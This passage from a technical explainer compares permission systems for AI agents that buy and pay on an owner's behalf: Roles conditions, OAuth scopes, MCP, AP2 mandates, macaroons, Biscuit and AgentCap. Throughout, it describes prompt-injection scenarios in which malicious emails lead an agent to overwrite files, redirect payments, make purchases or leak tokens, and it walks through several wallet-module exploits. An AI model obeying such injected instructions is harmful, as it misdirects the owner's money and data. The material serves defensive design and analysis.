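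Besides `WithinRatio`, version 3 adds operators that go through two lists in parallel. If a batch payment contains a list of recipients and a list of amounts, `ZipEvery` can give each vendor its own cap. Version 2 has no operator that pairs the lists. It can check that every recipient is approved and every amount is below $200, but the agent could still send the window cleaner an amount meant for the stationer.

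### Custom conditions

Both versions also have a `Custom` operator, which gets its result from another contract. Gnosis Guild's example checks whether the account owns a particular kind of digital collectible. That contract can run any test a programmer can write, but the tree shows only its address and settings. A reviewer also has to read the contract's code and anything that code depends on. The result may also change even if nobody edits the tree, for example when the account sells its collectible.

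Gnosis Guild says that custom conditions must not keep a record that they update with every check, so a custom condition should not enforce the ban on repeat purchases by counting orders itself. The check happens before the transaction has succeeded or failed. Suppose a condition counts boxes of paper and adds one when an order passes the check. If the order then fails, the count may still include that box, and the next order is refused even though the office never got its paper. Built-in allowances avoid this problem because Roles updates them only after the call succeeds. A custom condition could still read a record that something else keeps, such as a vendor's on-chain list of completed orders.

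### How ENS voters reviewed a policy

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has a public record of people reviewing a Roles policy. ENS members govern it by voting and employ the firm karpatkey (now kpk) to manage an endowment. The firm can make only transactions allowed by a policy that the members approved. The members face the same task as an AI agent's owner, although the manager here is a company.

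Early permission updates were hard to review. The *Self Audit* for one of them contains long tables of contract addresses, and the token approvals are described there as the "more readable" part. The move to version 2 of the Roles Modifier brought better review tools. Tally's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* (2024) dates the proposal to 1 July 2024 and records that it was carried out. With the links in the full text, ENS DAO's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, reviewers could compare the current and proposed policies side by side. Another view described the permissions as broader actions instead of individual contract functions.

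The richer language made part of the policy shorter. For swaps, the proposal listed 16 tokens that the manager could sell and 7 that it could buy, so a reviewer could read 23 entries instead of checking 105 separate pairs. The lists also show that the manager may sell minor tokens such as CRV but may not buy more of them, which is a sensible restriction.

Still, the proposal asked members with the necessary technical expertise for a close examination. kpk itself says that defining permissions takes an intimate understanding of the underlying services and their contracts. In the next proposal, ENS DAO reported feedback that an independent review would help voters and reduce "delegate fatigue" (delegates cast votes for other members). The manager hired ThirdGuard to do the review, so the company that the policy restricts also chose the policy's reviewer. A 2026 update, ENS DAO's *Endowment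 permissions to KPK*, gives reviewers the policy file and a simulation of the transaction that would install it.

Reviewers can compare two versions of a policy with less work than reading the whole policy, but they have to assume that the old version was sound. They can also miss how a new permission combines with an old one. If an agent can already pay approved vendors, permission to edit the vendor list is dangerous because the agent could add a vendor and then pay it, yet the change would appear as a single added line. A program that compares everything the two policies allow could catch this. The successful vote in 2024 doesn't show how many people examined the changes, or whether they would have noticed a dangerous one.

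### When the account skips the check

Users also cannot tell from reading a policy whether the account enforces it on every transaction. Quantstamp's late-2023 audit, *Alchemy Modular Account*, found that a session key with a spending limit on a token could drain all of that token from the account. The module checked every call in a batch before running any of them. When a call approved a service to withdraw tokens, the module counted only the increase over the approval in place before the batch ran.

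Suppose the limit is 10 USDC and the key's holder has already approved their own contract to withdraw 10. They then send a batch in which that contract withdraws the 10 USDC and the account approves another 10. When the module checks the batch, the old approval is still in place, so the module calculates 10 − 10 = 0 and counts no new spending. The holder can repeat the batch until the account has no USDC left. Alchemy fixed the flaw by counting every approval in full, as Circle's wallets do.

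NIST's *CVE-2025-46834 Detail* records a simpler mistake in a later version of Alchemy's account. The owner could list the contracts a session key was allowed to use, but the module did not check the list when a request arrived through the `executeUserOp` function. The holder of any session key could use that route to transfer all the tokens out of the account, remove the key's restrictions, or take over keys with greater powers. Alchemy has fixed this too.

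Roles had a serious failure in June 2026, when attackers forged other people's approvals. *Post-Mortem* (Youngman, 2026) describes the attack on Gnosis Pay, a payment card service that used the Roles and Delay modules from Zodiac. The modules check some signatures by calling another contract. They read the contract's response but did not check whether the call had succeeded, so an attacker could write a contract that deliberately failed while returning the code for "valid". The attackers took about $1.5 million and left another $300,000 inaccessible. Gnosis covered the losses. The bug came from a signature feature added in October 2023, not from the condition language, and the fix was to check both the response and whether the call had succeeded. According to ENS DAO (2026), kpk patched its copy of Roles and found no effect on the endowment.

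## OAuth scopes and signed payment mandates

An owner can install a policy module only in an account they control. Email, calendars, online shops and most payment services run on the computers of other companies, which decide what permissions exist and check each request against them. The usual way to grant these permissions is OAuth, a standard that lets an app act in someone's account without learning the password.

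### From the consent screen to a payment

Suppose the office pays its vendors through an online payment service. With the agent's software as the app, OAuth works roughly like this:

1. The software opens the service's login page in the owner's browser. The address contains a scope string, such as `invoices:read payments:write`, which lists the permissions the software wants.
2. The owner logs in and sees a consent screen: "This app wants to view your invoices and make payments." The owner approves.
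3. The browser returns to the agent's software with a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
4. To pay Northside Paper $64, the software sends a payment request with the token attached. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the method, meaning the function that the software is calling. If they do, the service makes the payment.

With OAuth scopes, the service is the reference monitor and the permission language is a list of names. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes each scope as a set of methods, so a token with two scopes allows every method in either set, whatever the arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the same criticism, that a scope limits the operator (pay) but not the operands (this vendor, this amount).

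The scope `payments:write` therefore expresses none of the office's six requirements. A $64 payment to Northside and a $6,400 payment to a stranger use the same method, so the scope provides neither a cap nor a vendor list. It keeps no record of earlier payments, so it cannot enforce the weekly total or the ban on repeat purchases. It also cannot depend on where an account number came from or whether anybody needs the goods. The service may have its own limits, but the owner cannot set them through the scope.

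A scope can even allow a purchase the owner didn't want. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent may still have a valid token that permits checkout, perhaps from an approval weeks earlier. If the agent uses it, the retailer completes the sale, because the instruction not to buy stayed in the agent provider's system.

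### Why scopes are coarse

A service could offer finer scopes, such as `payments:northside:max200`, but it would have to name each one, explain it on a consent screen and enforce it in code. With 300 vendors and 20 possible caps, one method would need 6,000 scopes.

Real services offer far fewer scopes than methods. In the documentation that Zhu and colleagues collected, Gmail had 10 scopes for 79 methods, and Google's cloud storage had 5 for 81. Slack, a workplace chat service, divided access more finely, with 84 scopes for 247 methods, but its standard permission to send a message typically lets an app write to anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a system could restrict the agent to one recipient, but warn that people who have to approve every such detail may start approving requests without reading them.

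Developers can also choose a broad scope where a narrow one would do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published catalogue of 517 APIs, which lists the scopes that authorize each method. Any one of these scopes is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

### Permissions with amounts and payees

Rich Authorization Requests, which the internet standard RFC 9396 defined in 2023, replace the bare name with a structured object. As *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) puts it, they carry "structured authorization details". A simplified request for one payment might look like this:

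```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "64.00" },
  "creditorName": "Northside Paper",
  "creditorAccount": "Northside's account number"
}]
```

The consent screen can now show "Pay Northside Paper $64", and the service can refuse a payment with a different amount or account. But the owner has to approve each payment, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. A service could define another type for a standing budget, with a weekly total and a vendor list.

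RFC 9396 does not define any types. It requires each object to have a `type` and suggests a few common fields, such as `actions`, but leaves the rest to the service. As with Ethereum's ERC-7715, whoever defines the type decides whether an amount such as "64.00" is exact or a maximum. An agent that uses ten payment services might have to handle ten definitions.

Adoption of RFC 9396 has been patchy. Some makers of login software, including Auth0, support it. OpenID4VCI, a standard for issuing digital credentials, uses it to let an app specify which credential it is requesting. More importantly for agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does not include RFC 9396 among the standards its authorization is based on.

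### Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, 28 July version) makes authorization optional for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. If a server uses authorization over the web and receives a request without a token, it should reply with the scopes needed, such as `files:read`. The agent's software should then ask the user for only those scopes.

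If the server names no scopes, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic functions need, so this fallback is safe as long as the server's developers kept the list short. Most of the specification's advice about narrow scopes is recommended rather than required, but the software must state which server a token is for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other.

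Suppose the office's agent begins with `catalog:read` and then tries to place an order. The server rejects the request and returns the missing scope, `orders:write`, and the software sends the owner to a new consent screen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this step-up authorization. The new request should also include the old scopes so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, links this rule to long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed.

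The drawback is that permissions accumulate. If the agent later needs `vendors:write` to correct an address, its token lets it both place orders and edit the vendor list, the risky pair described earlier, even though the owner approved each permission separately. The software could request a narrower token for each job, and some other kinds of token let the holder narrow them without contacting the server.

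The specification does allow finer rules, because a server may choose the required scopes according to a call's arguments. For example, it could require `payments:small` for payments up to $200 and `payments:large` above that. An owner who wants a $200 cap can then grant just `payments:small`, but this works only because the server's developers happened to choose the same threshold.

### More access than the job needs

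Researchers can measure which scopes websites ask for because they appear in the login request. *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) describes a tool that opens a site in an automated browser, finds the login button and extracts the scopes. Deciding which scopes the site needs is harder. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes.

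The evidence for agents comes from a much smaller sample. Zhu and colleagues studied nine built-in connectors, which link ChatGPT or Claude to other services. They compared the permissions each connector requested at setup with the smallest set that would support its advertised tools. Six of the nine requested more than they needed. The table shows how many methods each set allows.

| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: smallest set | Claude: requested | Claude: smallest set |
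|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not examined | not examined |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read emails, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete them. The results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since. Counting methods is also a crude way to measure harm, because permission to delete emails matters more than several extra ways to list them.

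Unused access becomes dangerous when somebody steals the token. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's threat researchers dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and said they might have affected more than 700 organizations. A chatbot that talks to website visitors needs to look up and record potential customers, but the tokens also gave access to support cases. These sometimes contained passwords and cloud access keys, which the attackers searched for. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text.

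Salesforce's general scope for such apps, `api`, lets an app reach whatever the connected user can reach through Salesforce's programming interfaces. To keep a chatbot out of the support cases, a company has to connect it through a user account with fewer rights. A restricted account would not have prevented the theft, but it would have left the attackers much less to copy. The attackers could use the tokens because tokens of this kind normally work for anyone who holds them.

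### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope tries to find the smallest set of permissions for each task automatically. It sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's real tokens away from the agent. The agent first submits a plan listing the methods it wants to call. MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs and asks the user whether to allow any new ones always, for this session, once, or not at all. It then checks every call against the approved scopes before forwarding it.

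Some methods can be authorized in several ways, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so MiniScope has to choose among scopes. It looks for scopes that cover every call in the plan and have the smallest total, adding up the number of methods each scope allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately can give a larger total. Suppose the office's agent needs to look up an old order and repeat it. One scope allows the lookup and 5 other methods, another allows the reorder and 6 others, and a third allows both and 7 others. The narrowest scopes for the two methods give a total of 6 + 7 = 13, while the third scope gives 9, so MiniScope chooses the third.

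In Google Calendar, this measure leads MiniScope to rank the scope for reading events in general below the scope for reading only public events, because the second supports more methods. A user who wanted to keep private meetings private would reverse that order. *Incomparable Minima* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether only one set can have the lowest count. If two sets tie, the count gives the user no reason to prefer either.

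Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, using requests generated by a language model. Its checks added 1–6% to the running time. On tasks spanning several apps, the agent took 4.91 seconds without MiniScope and 5.23 with it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost an extra $0.063 each. Commercial models matched MiniScope's choice 70–83% of the time, and open models only 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be slower than MiniScope's small calculation.

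In one example attack, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting messages needs a broader scope than replying, so MiniScope asks the user for permission, and the user refuses. If an email instead tells the office's agent to pay a different account, `payments:write` already covers the call, so MiniScope forwards it. Zhu and colleagues state this limit.

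The protection also depends on people reading the prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. The users were simulated too, so the results do not show how soon a real person would start clicking "Always allow".

### What the owner signs in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the seller and the payment company a signed statement of what the buyer authorized. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a potential attacker.

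The signed statements are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the buyer's payment provider. If the owner is present, the owner sees the final order and signs both. Otherwise the owner signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain constraints. The agent later fills in a specific order and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. For the office, the open mandates might contain:

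```
Open Checkout Mandate
  line_items:         1 × PAPER-80 "A4 paper, standard"
                      or PAPER-90 "A4 paper, heavy"
                      1 × TONER-12 "Black toner"
  allowed_merchants:  Northside Paper, Harbour Office

Open Payment Mandate
  amount_range:       at most 20000 cents, USD
  allowed_payees:     Northside Paper, Harbour Office
  reference:          fingerprint of the Checkout Mandate
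```

Each mandate also contains the agent's public key and should have an early expiry date. Someone who steals an open mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. The Drift tokens lacked this protection.

The merchant checks the items and the payment provider checks the payment. The items pass only if the order contains one of the two papers, one toner and nothing else. Other constraints can limit the payment method, the payment date, how often the agent may reuse a mandate, and the total it may spend. A checker that does not recognize a constraint must treat it as failed, which is a sensible use of default denial.

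The text in quotation marks is for people to read. The merchant matches items only by their codes, so the title "A4 paper, standard" has no effect on the check. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 requires an interface without a language model to display the draft and collect the owner's signature. But if a prompt-injected agent pairs the title "A4 paper" with the code for an espresso machine, the owner may sign the mandate, and the order would pass the merchant's check. The owner also has to notice anything odd in the merchant names and card descriptions.

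| Requirement | Rich Authorization Request for one payment | Open AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No payment above $200 | Fixed amount | `amount_range` |
| 2. Only approved vendors | Fixed payee | Lists of merchants and payees |
| 3. At most $500 a week | No | With a new mandate and budget each week |
| 4. Never the same item twice in a week | No | Within one order, by quantity |
| 5. Payment details only from the vendor register | If the owner compares the account number | Largely, if the owner checks the payees |
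| 6. Only what the office needs, at a fair price | Owner judges each payment | Owner approves the items and a maximum price |

The weekly limit is hard to express because a mandate's `budget` covers its whole life. Setting the reuse frequency to `WEEKLY` does not help, since that requires a gap of about a week between payments. The owner could instead sign a new payment mandate every week, with a $500 budget and reuse on demand. The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines `amount_range` in cents but gives a maximum of 100.50 in its example, and it does not specify a unit for `budget`. If a wallet and a payment provider interpret these fields differently, the limits they apply could differ by a factor of 100.

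AP2 relies partly on the agent to prevent repeat orders. An agent could present the same open mandate to both Northside and Harbour, and each would see a valid order for one box of paper. AP2 prohibits this and suggests that ordinary code should check each order before the agent's key signs it. Payment providers may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. The item list is also weakly protected, because the merchants who enforce it profit from the sale and the payment provider never sees it. If a merchant ignored the list, the buyer would have to dispute the purchase afterwards.

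### What a signature leaves open

After a purchase, the merchant returns a signed receipt for the order, and the payment processor returns one for the payment. In a dispute, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the parties to recompute the fingerprints that link the mandates, the order and the receipts. If the fingerprints match, the records show which constraints the owner signed, which order the agent's key approved and what the merchant agreed to supply. They can show, for example, that a merchant accepted an order for an espresso machine under a mandate for paper. The specification leaves open how long anyone must keep the records and how an adjudicator obtains them. The payment networks decide who pays for a bad purchase.

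The records cannot show that the mandate matched what the user wanted. An earlier version of AP2 describes a case where an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the final order without noticing. The signed order then proves that the user approved blue shoes, even though the agent made the mistake.

That version also let the user sign a description in ordinary language, which the merchant then had to interpret. In its main example, someone wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, "as close to the main stage as possible". The merchant has three seating options that fit. It can ask the buyer to choose, or it can sell the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. A buyer who gets the cheapest seats may feel cheated. The signature proves who approved the description, but whether the merchant broke the agreement depends on how one reads "as possible".

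Version 0.2 replaces the description with constraints that a program can check, so somebody has to interpret the request earlier. The agent translates "close to the stage" into a list of ticket codes, and the buyer has to judge whether those seats are close enough. Tickets that are not yet on sale may have no codes to list. Developers can add a constraint type for distance from the stage if they also define how to evaluate it. A merchant that does not support the new type returns an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent may then have to bring the buyer back to choose.

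## Capabilities that can be narrowed and passed on

The office's purchasing agent may delegate part of its job to a second agent, such as one that only orders paper. With OAuth, it usually has to pass on its whole access token or request a narrower one from the login service. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. In some designs, the holder can make a narrower copy without contacting another service.

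Most computer systems use lists instead. The list for the vendor register might let the owner read and change the register but let the agent only read it. When the agent asks for the register by name, the monitor identifies the agent and looks it up in the list. In a capability system, the agent presents a token that means "read the vendor register", and the monitor doesn't need to know who is asking. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call access under a list *ambient*, because a program uses it without choosing it.

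### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient access can go wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, provided a compiler for its customers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file called STAT, so the administrators let it write to any file in its own directory. Customers could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One customer chose BILL, the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to change BILL, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

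The compiler was acting partly for Tymshare and partly for the customer, and had no way to tell the operating system which of them a given write was for. Hardy considers making the compiler refuse to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files. The compiler could refuse to write to the whole directory, but somebody might have a good reason to put output there. The system's rule for opening a file kept growing until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", but the extra conditions didn't help because none of them recorded whose authority a given write was supposed to use.

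With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to change BILL would have no token for it, and giving the compiler the file's name would not grant access.

### Three malicious emails

Suppose the office's agent handles the inbox and can write to every file in a shared folder. An email asks it to save the attached invoice as `vendor-register.csv`. The agent obeys and overwrites the vendor register. As at Tymshare, the attacker named a file and the program used its own access to write to it. If the agent had held a capability only for the invoices folder, the attack would have failed.

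Two other emails would still work. One claims to come from Northside Paper and announces a new account number. If the agent's job includes updating the register, it rightly has a capability for that file, and the attacker only has to influence what the agent writes there. The other email says the office has run out of toner, so the agent orders some with its own payment capability.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that this limit is general. They count a program as safe if, for every file the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't affect its final contents or could have written the same contents directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker picks the file, but not those that influence the value a program writes, as with the account number, or the choice it makes, as with the toner. Capabilities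 alone rule out every attack only if the program never holds a capability for a file that needs protection, and Rajani and colleagues concede that this would make the program useless for almost any practical purpose. They propose tracking where each value came from instead.

Even the first attack is harder to rule out when a language model chooses which token to use. A compiler's code fixes that choice for each write. But an agent that holds tokens for both the invoices folder and the register chooses between them by reading text that includes the malicious email. Capabilities therefore protect an agent mainly by limiting which tokens it holds during a task.

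Common agent software often has a weaker control, a list of the tools an agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer set this list, but by default none of them checks whether the account or amount in a call is permitted. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A list of tools is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because it doesn't fix which account the tool acts on.

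Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, blocked the same call by comparing the account with a list of verified ones. An early version had a bug in its spending cap. The cap refused amounts greater than the ceiling but let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN is not greater than anything. Even a simple cap therefore has to define which values count as amounts.

### How a macaroon narrows a token

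*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions any holder can narrow. The token, called a macaroon, relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

Suppose the office's payment service has a secret key K and issues a token with three restrictions, known as caveats:

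```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "vendor is Northside Paper or Harbour Office")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < Friday 17:00")
```

Each code is the key for the next line. The finished token contains the four messages but only the last code, s3. When the agent presents the token with a $64 payment, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then checks the payment against every caveat.

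The purchasing agent can now let a second agent make payments of up to $70. It computes s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= 70") and passes on the five messages with s4 in place of s3. To remove the new caveat, the second agent would need s3, which it cannot work out from s4. To remove the $200 cap, it would need s1 to recompute the later codes. Adding "amount <= 5000" would not raise the limit, because a payment must satisfy all the caveats. The purchasing agent still has its broader token and must keep it from the second agent.

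A macaroon keeps no record of its own use, so the payment service still has to keep a running total to enforce a weekly limit. The service also has to be able to interpret each caveat and have the data needed to check it.

A caveat can require proof from someone else when the service cannot make a decision itself. For example, the owner could add a caveat that requires consent from an approval service. The caveat contains a new secret key, encrypted once for the approval service and once for the payment service. If the owner agrees to an order, the approval service uses the key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for an hour, which the payment service checks with its own copy of the key. The office can then enforce "only what the office needs" without a rule that defines need, although somebody still has to judge each order.

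*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to pass permissions between agents. Narrowing a token locally was about 30 times faster than obtaining a narrower one through OAuth, and the whole process needed about half as many network calls. The service that finally receives the token still has to ask a central server to verify it, because verification requires the secret key from which the token was made, and only that server holds the key.

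Narrowing also doesn't determine how broad the first token should be. If the token covers everything the user can do, any agent that fails to narrow it passes on all of the user's permissions. CAPMAS uses a small language model to pick the permissions that match the user's request, and in about 90% of tests it found all the necessary ones. In the rest, the agents would presumably lack a permission they needed.

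### A logic language inside the token

The macaroon design specifies how to chain caveats but not how to write them. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) complains that a caveat is basically a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a notation and write code to test it. Clever Cloud, a hosting company, therefore gave its own token, Biscuit, a language based on Datalog, in which a program consists of facts and rules for deriving further facts. A simplified Biscuit for the office might contain:

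```
supplies("Northside Paper", "paper");
supplies("Harbour Office", "toner");

check if vendor($v), item_type($t), supplies($v, $t);
check if amount($a), $a <= 200;
```

For each order, the payment service adds facts such as `vendor("Northside Paper")`, `item_type("paper")` and `amount(64)`. The first check passes only if the vendor supplies that type of item, and it works for any number of vendors. A holder narrows the token by appending a block with more checks, and an operation must pass all of them.

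Nothing that a holder adds to a macaroon can help a request succeed, but with Biscuit's richer language, a holder could try to widen a token by adding a fact such as `supplies("Attacker Ltd", "paper")`. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* explains that added blocks therefore may not contain facts about the token's basic rights.

Every service interprets Datalog's `<=` the same way, but services still have to agree on whether `amount` is in dollars or cents, as they do with AP2's mandates.

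Biscuit also uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify a token. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons anyway because Biscuit's signatures take longer to compute and its tokens are larger. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, says Biscuit "gets the most right" among existing tokens. But it notes that two organizations that adopt Biscuit separately still have no common way to identify each other's agents.

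### A new capability for every call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe AgentCap, a system that issues a separate capability for each tool call. The agent proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for it, and a gateway checks the token before running the tool. Adapted to the office, one permission could look like this:

```
grant pay_vendor {
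  action: write
  resource: "office_account/payments"
  intent: [restock_supplies, pay_invoice]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_register]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  deny_groups: [payments]
  bound_params: [account_number]
}
```

The token works for one call within 30 seconds. Before requesting it, the agent must hold a valid token for reading the register. The `bound_params` line makes the engine reject an account number that appears only in untrusted material, such as an email. The policy's author decides which sources count as trusted.

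A policy can contain four types of block besides `grant`. A `deny_combination` block stops an agent from holding certain permissions together, and a `delegation` block controls which agents may pass tokens to which others. An `on_trust` block withdraws permissions when an agent's trust score falls too low. A `workflow` block lists the permissions a legitimate task needs, for use by a program that checks the policy in advance.

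AgentCap's grammar cannot compare an amount with a number, so AgentCap alone cannot express the $200 cap. Its `budget` counts calls rather than dollars. A delegated token can have a shorter life or fewer calls than its parent, but it must keep the same action and resource. An agent therefore can't narrow a payment token to a single vendor, as it easily could with a macaroon.

The trust score can also block legitimate work. By default it starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. With the threshold above, which comes from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, one refusal lowers the score to 0.56 and stops all payments. Each normal action then closes 1% of the gap to 1, so the agent needs 79 of them to get back to 0.8. Any attempt to pay in the meantime is refused, which lowers the score further. An attacker who can provoke one refused call could stop the office from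 paying anyone for some time.

### Who chooses the intent label

The model supplies the label in the `intent` field, and the engine checks whether that label is on the permitted list. In the benchmark tests, the model also saw the permitted labels in each tool's description. The field therefore does not guarantee the office's sixth requirement, that the agent buy only what the office needs. An agent that an email has tricked into buying an espresso machine can label the purchase `restock_supplies`, perhaps believing the label is accurate, and pass the check, while a harmless purchase with an unlisted label would fail.

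The label ties a token to one declared purpose, so that the agent cannot reuse the token for another, and it records that purpose in the audit log. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that the label is not a trusted statement of purpose. In their example, an injected instruction to pay an attacker carries an acceptable label, and AgentCap stops the payment because the recipient came from an untrusted source. None of their five controlled scenarios tests the intent check by itself.

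| Requirement | Macaroon or Biscuit | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No payment above $200 | Yes | No |
| 2. Only approved vendors | Yes | Indirectly, if trusted sources name no other payees |
| 3. At most $500 a week | If the service keeps the total | No |
| 4. Never the same item twice in a week | If the service records the items | No |
| 5. Payment details only from the vendor register | By listing the account numbers | Yes, if the policy labels its sources correctly |
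| 6. Only what the office needs, at a fair price | If another service or a person approves | No, since the model chooses the label |

### What AgentCap stopped

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks in which the material an agent reads contains attacks. The last column of the table shows the change in the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

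| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

The goal of some of the remaining attacks was only to make the agent write a particular reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't list in `bound_params`, or a value from a source that it didn't mark as untrusted.

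These results are good, but they come from one run per setting, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, but they worked from descriptions of the tasks. An office owner who has to guess next month's tasks would probably leave more gaps and block more legitimate calls.

### Permissions that are harmful together

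An agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files, even if each permission seems reasonable alone. An AgentCap policy can put the two permissions in separate groups and forbid an agent from holding both in one session. The analyser then checks every pair of permissions before anyone uses the policy. For a customer-service policy with 8 permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found 6 that the policy prohibited. It also found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold a second permission too, and another rule forbade holding both. A person reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this conflict.

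AgentCap's exclusion rules work only on pairs. An owner might want to let one agent do any two of requesting, approving and paying for an order, but not all three, so that another agent always has to be involved. AgentCap turns a ban on doing all three into a ban on each pair, so the agent could do only one of them.

Expiry causes a different problem, because a file's contents stay in the agent's working text after the token for reading it expires. If an expired token no longer counts as held, the agent can read the file, wait (say, 30 seconds) for the token to expire and then send the email. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has read.

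Dividing permissions among several agents does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose one office agent pays approved vendors and another decides which vendors to approve. Neither can pay a stranger alone, but the first can submit a request whose wording persuades the second to approve one. Parisel calls this decision manipulation and proposes a way to find it before the agents start work. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions are far enough apart in the organization. It then looks for three patterns along the arrows:

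- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it.
- An agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- A chain of influence connects areas that the organization wants to keep separate, such as finance and production systems.

The organization picks the threshold for "far enough apart." In Parisel's worked example it is about 0.219, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. Two resources within finance are at most 0.0625 apart. If the vendor list, the payments, and everything else the two agents can use all belong to finance, the method draws no arrow between the agents and misses the scheme. A lower threshold would catch it but leave more arrows to review. Parisel offers a worked example rather than a test on real systems, so it is hard to say how many of the warnings would be useful.

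### Taking a capability back

Contrary to a long-standing objection to capabilities, Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can revoke object capabilities and control who ends up with them. In an object-capability system, the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data and controls every transfer.

To make access revocable, the owner gives the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the payment service. When the owner switches the forwarder off, the agent loses access, and so does anyone it shared the capability with. A program can pass a capability only to another program that it can already reach, so an auditor can trace the connections and rule out every unconnected program. The remaining programs are possible holders, and there may be many more of them than actual holders.

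Macaroons and Biscuits are strings, which a holder can copy and send to anyone. Miller and colleagues accept that both objections hold for capabilities that work like copyable keys. The problem is worse for an AI agent if its tokens appear in the text the model reads, because an attacker could send an email telling the model to paste one into a reply.

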